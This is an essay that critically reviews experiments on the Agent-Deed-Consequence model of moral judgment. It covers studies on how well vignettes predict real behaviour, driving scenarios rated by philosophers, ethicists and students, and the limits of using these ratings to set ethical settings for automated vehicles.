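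The other study is by Petzold and Wolbring, who randomly divided 280 German students into two groups. One group received an email, apparently sent to them by mistake, that awarded a scholarship to a stranger. The other group saw a picture of such an email and said how likely they would be to alert the sender. In 66.5% of the survey answers, students said they would definitely reply, but only 37.9% of the students who got the email did so. The two groups were more alike in how they responded to the email's details. Compared with a €100 book grant, a full scholarship of €897 a month raised the actual reply rate by about 20 percentage points and also raised stated intentions to reply. Whether the stranger's name was German or Arabic made no detectable difference in either group, but with only 140 students per group, even a sizeable difference could have gone undetected.

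In a larger test, vignettes predicted employers' real behavior poorly. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers offering apprenticeships. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to judge very similar applicants in a survey, and 480 completed it.

| Effect on the chance of an invitation | Real applications | Survey |
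|---|---|---|
| Turkish instead of German name | -7.0 points | -0.1 points |
| Dropped out of university, instead of never attending | +2.8 points | -5.0 points |

The overall invitation rates were fairly close, at 54% in reality and 59% in the survey. The students' email experiment had the opposite result, with similar effects but very different overall rates. Employers might hide ethnic discrimination in a survey, but they have little reason to hide what they think of university dropouts, and their survey answers about dropouts also failed to match their real decisions. The mismatch persisted when Forster and Neugebauer looked only at employers who were less inclined to give socially desirable answers, or who took more time over the survey, and when they compared the real and stated decisions of the same employers. The researchers cite two earlier hiring studies with similar mismatches,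 including one in which employers said they were open to hiring former offenders but did not follow through when such people applied.

Petzold and Wolbring think the trouble involved in acting may explain why some vignettes predict behaviour and others don't. Answering a misdirected email takes a minute, so people can easily do what they consider right. Vignettes should predict less well when the respectable answer is easy to give in a survey but hard to act on. Refusing to work with Alexandra looks like such a case, because it takes one click on a questionnaire but in an office could mean a quarrel with a colleague or an awkward talk with the boss, who may assign the teams anyway. If so, the 2.45-point effect of the Deed on willingness probably overstates how much her drug use would change what colleagues do. This is a guess, because nobody has tested it in an office.

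The advice on ethics training that Sattler and colleagues draw from their results depends on that missing step. There is more reason to trust the acceptability ratings, because Forster and Neugebauer still recommend vignettes for studying how people form moral and other judgments, their original purpose.

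## Do the results hold for driving, for trained ethicists and on video?

Most bad deeds in everyday driving are small, such as rolling past a stop sign. Pflanzer and colleagues tested whether the model also works there by surveying 274 philosophers, all with at least a master's degree in the subject. They chose philosophers because people with that training should have fairly settled views about moral theory.

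Each philosopher read one version of each of two stories. The Intersection scenario was the school run with the caring or abusive parent, and its bad outcome was a minor accident that made the child miss school. In the Pet scenario, a man who is kind or resentful towards a stray dog drives his disabled mother's cat to the animal hospital. He either obeys the traffic rules or ignores a stop sign, and either delivers the cat safely or causes an accident. The acceptability question was almost the same as in 2018.

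All three components had significant effects in the predicted direction. A good Deed raised the rating by 2.73 points, a good Agent by about 2.07 (inferred from the test statistics) and a good Consequence by 1.08. Pflanzer and colleagues had tentatively expected this order, and Dubljević and colleagues found the same order in the syphilis story.

### The story that didn't work

When the researchers analysed the stories separately, they found that nearly all of this came from the school run. The three components and the philosophers' preferred moral theory together explained about 49% of the variation in ratings of the school run, but only about 8% for the Pet scenario. Even the 8% is an overestimate, because the analysis fitted 23 terms to 273 ratings, and that many terms would explain about 8% of the variation in random numbers. Such a broad test could miss a small effect of one component,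 but probably not an effect of 2 points.

Pflanzer and colleagues then dropped the Pet scenario and tested their hypotheses again on the school run alone. The three main effects were again significant, and larger than before. This isn't a second confirmation, because they had already analysed these ratings and kept this story for showing the effects. They had written two stories to show that the model's predictions hold in different situations, but the predictions held in only one.

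The researchers suggest that the Pet scenario may not have conveyed the good and bad descriptions clearly, which is plausible because readers may not care much how a man feels about a stray dog. But the paper reports no separate manipulation check. Pflanzer and colleagues validated their stories by showing that acceptability ratings differed between the good and bad versions, which is what the hypotheses predict. If a story counts as valid only when it produces the predicted effects, no story can count against the model. They could have asked some readers to rate the driver, the driving and the outcome separately, to find out whether the story was unclear or the prediction was wrong.

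The figure of 2.73 points probably describes the school run alone. According to the published averages, the Deed made a difference of about 2.5 points in that scenario. If it made almost no difference in the failed Pet scenario, the average across both should be about 1.25.

In that story the Agent affected ratings about as much as the Deed (2.4 points against 2.5). A caring parent who sped up at the light got an average rating of 4.6, and an abusive parent who stopped got 4.7. As in the earlier experiments on lying and drug use, a good Deed raised ratings more when the Agent was good. Stopping at the light raised the caring parent's rating by 3.2 points and the abusive parent's by 1.8.

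### The same stories on paper and on screen

Pflanzer and colleagues recommended refining or replacing stories that performed poorly. Fifteen months later, the same four researchers reused the Pet scenario, slightly adapted, alongside the school run. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) report two studies in *Goodness behind a wheel*. For the first, which tested professional ethicists, they invited nearly 4,000 scholars who had submitted work to a bioethics journal. About half of the participants read the stories, and the others watched computer-animated versions.

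The analysis included 457 of the 796 participants. The researchers removed people who skipped too many questions or gave nearly the same answer throughout, along with responses that software flagged as coming from bots. The 43% loss is large, but it was similar among readers (44%) and viewers (41%), so it probably doesn't explain the differences between the two groups. The table shows the main effects in points, with Cohen's d in brackets.

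| | Agent | Deed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.06 (0.50) | -1.37 (-0.69) | 1.97 (0.99) |
| Video | 3.72 (1.88) | 1.66 (0.84) | 0.13 (0.07) |
| Both groups | 2.39 (1.21) | 0.14 (0.07) | 1.05 (0.53) |

The Deed had strong but opposite effects on viewers and readers, which cancel out in the combined figures and make it appear not to matter. Viewers preferred drivers who obeyed the traffic rules, while readers rated drivers who broke them 1.37 points higher. The readers' preference is too large to be plausibly explained by chance (standard error 0.20). It contradicts both the model's hypothesis about the Deed and the 2025 result, in which philosophers who read nearly the same stories preferred drivers who obeyed.

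Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation but offer three possibilities. In a written story, the violation may stand out less than the driver's character and the outcome. Readers may have regarded the violation as minor or justified. Or the text may have let them imagine circumstances that made it reasonable. The researchers say their design cannot distinguish between these.

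If readers hardly noticed the violation or thought it trivial, it should have lowered the driver's rating only slightly, not raised it. Readers who believed the driver was right to hurry might have preferred the rule-breaker. But the philosophers in 2025 also read only text, and none of the three suggestions explains why they reacted differently.

The published results combine the two stories, so the reversal could come from the school run, the Pet scenario or both. Swapping the labels for good and bad deeds in the text group's data would also produce a reversal. Nothing in the paper points to such a mistake, but other researchers could check because Cecchini and colleagues offer to share the raw data.

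The outcome made no detectable difference to viewers' judgments. A statistical comparison favoured a model with no effect of the outcome by about 7 to 1. Cecchini and colleagues had expected a collision to have more impact on screen. They point out that both clips open with striking cruelty, by an abusive parent in one and a man who is violent towards a stray dog in the other. Viewers may have been so struck by this that they overlooked the minor crash at the end.

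If that is right, the result may be due more to these opening scenes than to video in general. A filmed act of cruelty shows tone and severity that a written phrase leaves open, so viewers may have seen a worse Agent than readers did. Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that such strong portrayals may have exaggerated the influence of character. They also note that earlier studies of life-and-death dilemmas had found either no difference between formats or more attention to consequences in virtual reality, whereas in this experiment video made consequences matter less.

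### Students in a 360-degree gallery

For their second study, Cecchini and colleagues showed animated clips to students in a room where eight projectors surrounded them with the scene. The 146 students in the final analysis had no formal background in moral philosophy. Each watched 15 clips, three from each of five stories. The researchers kept the school run and the Pet scenario and added three: a man driving his pregnant wife to hospital when a cow crosses the road, a woman who must give way to an ambulance on a narrow mountain road, and a fire marshal dealing with a riot.

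All three hypotheses held. When students rated acceptability for themselves, a good Agent raised the rating by 3.27 points (d = 1.16), a good Deed by 0.88 (d = 0.31) and a good Consequence by 0.73 (d = 0.26). Their ratings of acceptability for society followed the same pattern.

Five stories are a clear improvement on two, but the published results are averages, so they don't show whether each component mattered in every story. Cecchini and colleagues find it encouraging that the results fitted the model better as the presentation became more realistic. However, the second study also had different participants, more stories and a within-subject design, and any of these could have produced the better fit.

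The researchers also left out the all-good and all-bad versions of each story, for which the model makes its clearest predictions. This created a statistical problem as well. These six versions remained:

| Good Agent | Bad Agent |
|---|---|
| A+D+C- | A-D+C+ |
| A+D-C+ | A-D+C- |
| A+D-C- | A-D-C+ |

The Deed is good in one of the three versions with a good Agent and in two of the three with a bad Agent. The same pattern holds for every other pair of components, so when one is good, the other tends to be bad (a correlation of -0.33). With all eight versions, the correlation would be zero.

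As a result, subtracting the average for bad Deeds from the average for good Deeds no longer isolates the effect of the Deed. Two of the three good Deeds have a bad Agent, which pulls their average down. If the effects add up, the subtraction gives the Deed effect minus a third of the Agent effect and minus a third of the Consequence effect. The main effects reported above avoid this problem because the researchers estimated all three components together.

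### Do ethicists of different schools disagree?

Neither paper found reliable evidence that people give more weight to the component their preferred moral theory emphasises. NC State's press release about the 2025 study, *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?*, presents this lack of evidence as agreement. In it, Dubljević says that philosophers of every school reached the same conclusions and that "we can generalize the findings". The release does not mention the failed Pet scenario.

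The 2025 data can't support such a strong claim. Pflanzer and colleagues used a computer procedure to sort the philosophers into three groups by their PPIMT answers. It classed only 37 as deontologists, about five for each version of a story, so the study could have missed even a large difference. The labels are also doubtful, because the supposed virtue ethicists scored higher on the deontology items (5.47 out of 7) than the supposed deontologists did (5.15). The supposed virtue ethicists seem to have agreed with most of the questionnaire.

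The first study from 2026 is better evidence because it had 142 to 149 ethicists in each group. It also found no significant differences, and no link between the ratings and psychopathic traits, which the researchers measured with another questionnaire.

Among the students, the overall test for differences between the groups was again not significant, although for personal ratings it came fairly close (p = 0.071). A separate analysis favoured a model without such differences by about 63 to 1. But the students whom Cecchini and colleagues had classified as deontologists, who say they care about rules and so should rate rule-following higher, rated rule-breaking higher instead, by 0.39 points for themselves and 0.22 for society.

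The missing versions may have contributed to this. The researchers made this comparison in an analysis of the separate versions and don't report whether they corrected for the imbalance. If they simply subtracted the averages, the main effects for all students would produce differences of -0.45 for personal ratings and -0.32 for social ones, close to the deontologists' results, even though obeying the rules raised ratings by about 0.9 points. But the same calculation gives -0.65 for the consequentialists' personal ratings of good and bad outcomes, where the researchers found -0.09, so the imbalance is only a possible explanation.

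### From human drivers to automated vehicles

In 2023, NC State announced that the team wanted to collect ratings from thousands of people to create algorithms for automated vehicles. The three driving studies published since then have a combined 877 participants in their final samples. Pflanzer and colleagues propose that a vehicle's ethical settings should give each component a value from 0 to 1 and account for its relative weight. They also see the lack of disagreement between schools of philosophy as a promising basis for guidelines that many people would accept.

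All the drivers in these stories are human. This is a particular problem for the Agent, the component with the most consistent effect in 2026, because an automated vehicle cannot be an abusive parent. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that it could show something like character through its driving style, such as how it accelerates and brakes or how courteous it is at intersections. But in the two stories that both papers used, readers and viewers learned about the driver's character from how he or she treated a child or a dog. The large effect of such cruelty doesn't show how much people would care about abrupt braking. Cecchini and colleagues recommend testing subtler differences, such as driving style, and say the finding needs confirmation from a first-person perspective before it becomes a recommendation for designers.

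Another difficulty is that participants knew how each drive had ended. If two drivers run the same red light at the same speed and only one happens to hit another car, many people would judge that driver more harshly, although both made the same choice and took the same risk. Philosophers call it moral luck when people are judged differently because of something they didn't control. Pflanzer and colleagues warn that a bad outcome may also make the driver seem more reckless, in which case the Consequence affects how people judge the Agent.

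An automated vehicle has to act before anyone knows the outcome, so its decisions depend on how likely a collision is and how serious it would be. Ratings of drives that ended well or badly don't show how much extra risk people would accept to get a child to school on time. They may also include a reaction to the outcome that people would reject on reflection. In Kneer and Machery's experiment, most people who saw both the lucky and the unlucky mother rated them as equally wrong. Researchers could avoid the problem by describing the chance of a collision and ending the story before the outcome.

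The participants also judged as observers, who tend to attribute a stranger's driving to ability or character and to underestimate the effect of circumstances. Both papers defend this choice by pointing out that other road users, the public and regulators will also judge automated vehicles from the outside. That is a good reason to use observers when studying public acceptance, but their judgments don't show what people would do at the wheel or want their own car to do. Sattler and colleagues at least asked about intentions in their workplace experiment, but the driving studies didn't. Both papers recommend putting participants in a driving simulator, or making them passengers in an automated vehicle that follows the model.

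### Tests by other researchers

No group without Dubljević appears to have published an experimental test of the ADC model, on driving or any other subject. Published criticism from outside is also scarce. One example, *A methodology for ethical decision‑making in automated vehicles* (Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, 2025), calls the model a valuable starting point but objects that it often isn't detailed enough to specify what a vehicle should consider within each component.

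In the school run scenario, for example, the bad Consequence combines a minor accident with a missed day of school, so we can't tell from the ratings how much each contributed. An automated vehicle would need to treat injury, damage and delay separately, because avoiding one can make another more likely.

Gros and colleagues favour a rival framework, augmented utilitarianism, which also combines elements of the three moral theories but divides them into more specific factors. They asked 100 people, recruited on a university campus, how relevant factors such as physical harm, legality and time of arrival were in various traffic situations. Ratings for four factors, including physical harm and the legality of the vehicle's action, differed between life-and-death and ordinary situations. This fits the evidence from the ADC experiments that the weights depend on the situation. It does not test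 the model, however, because participants did not rate the acceptability of anyone's conduct.
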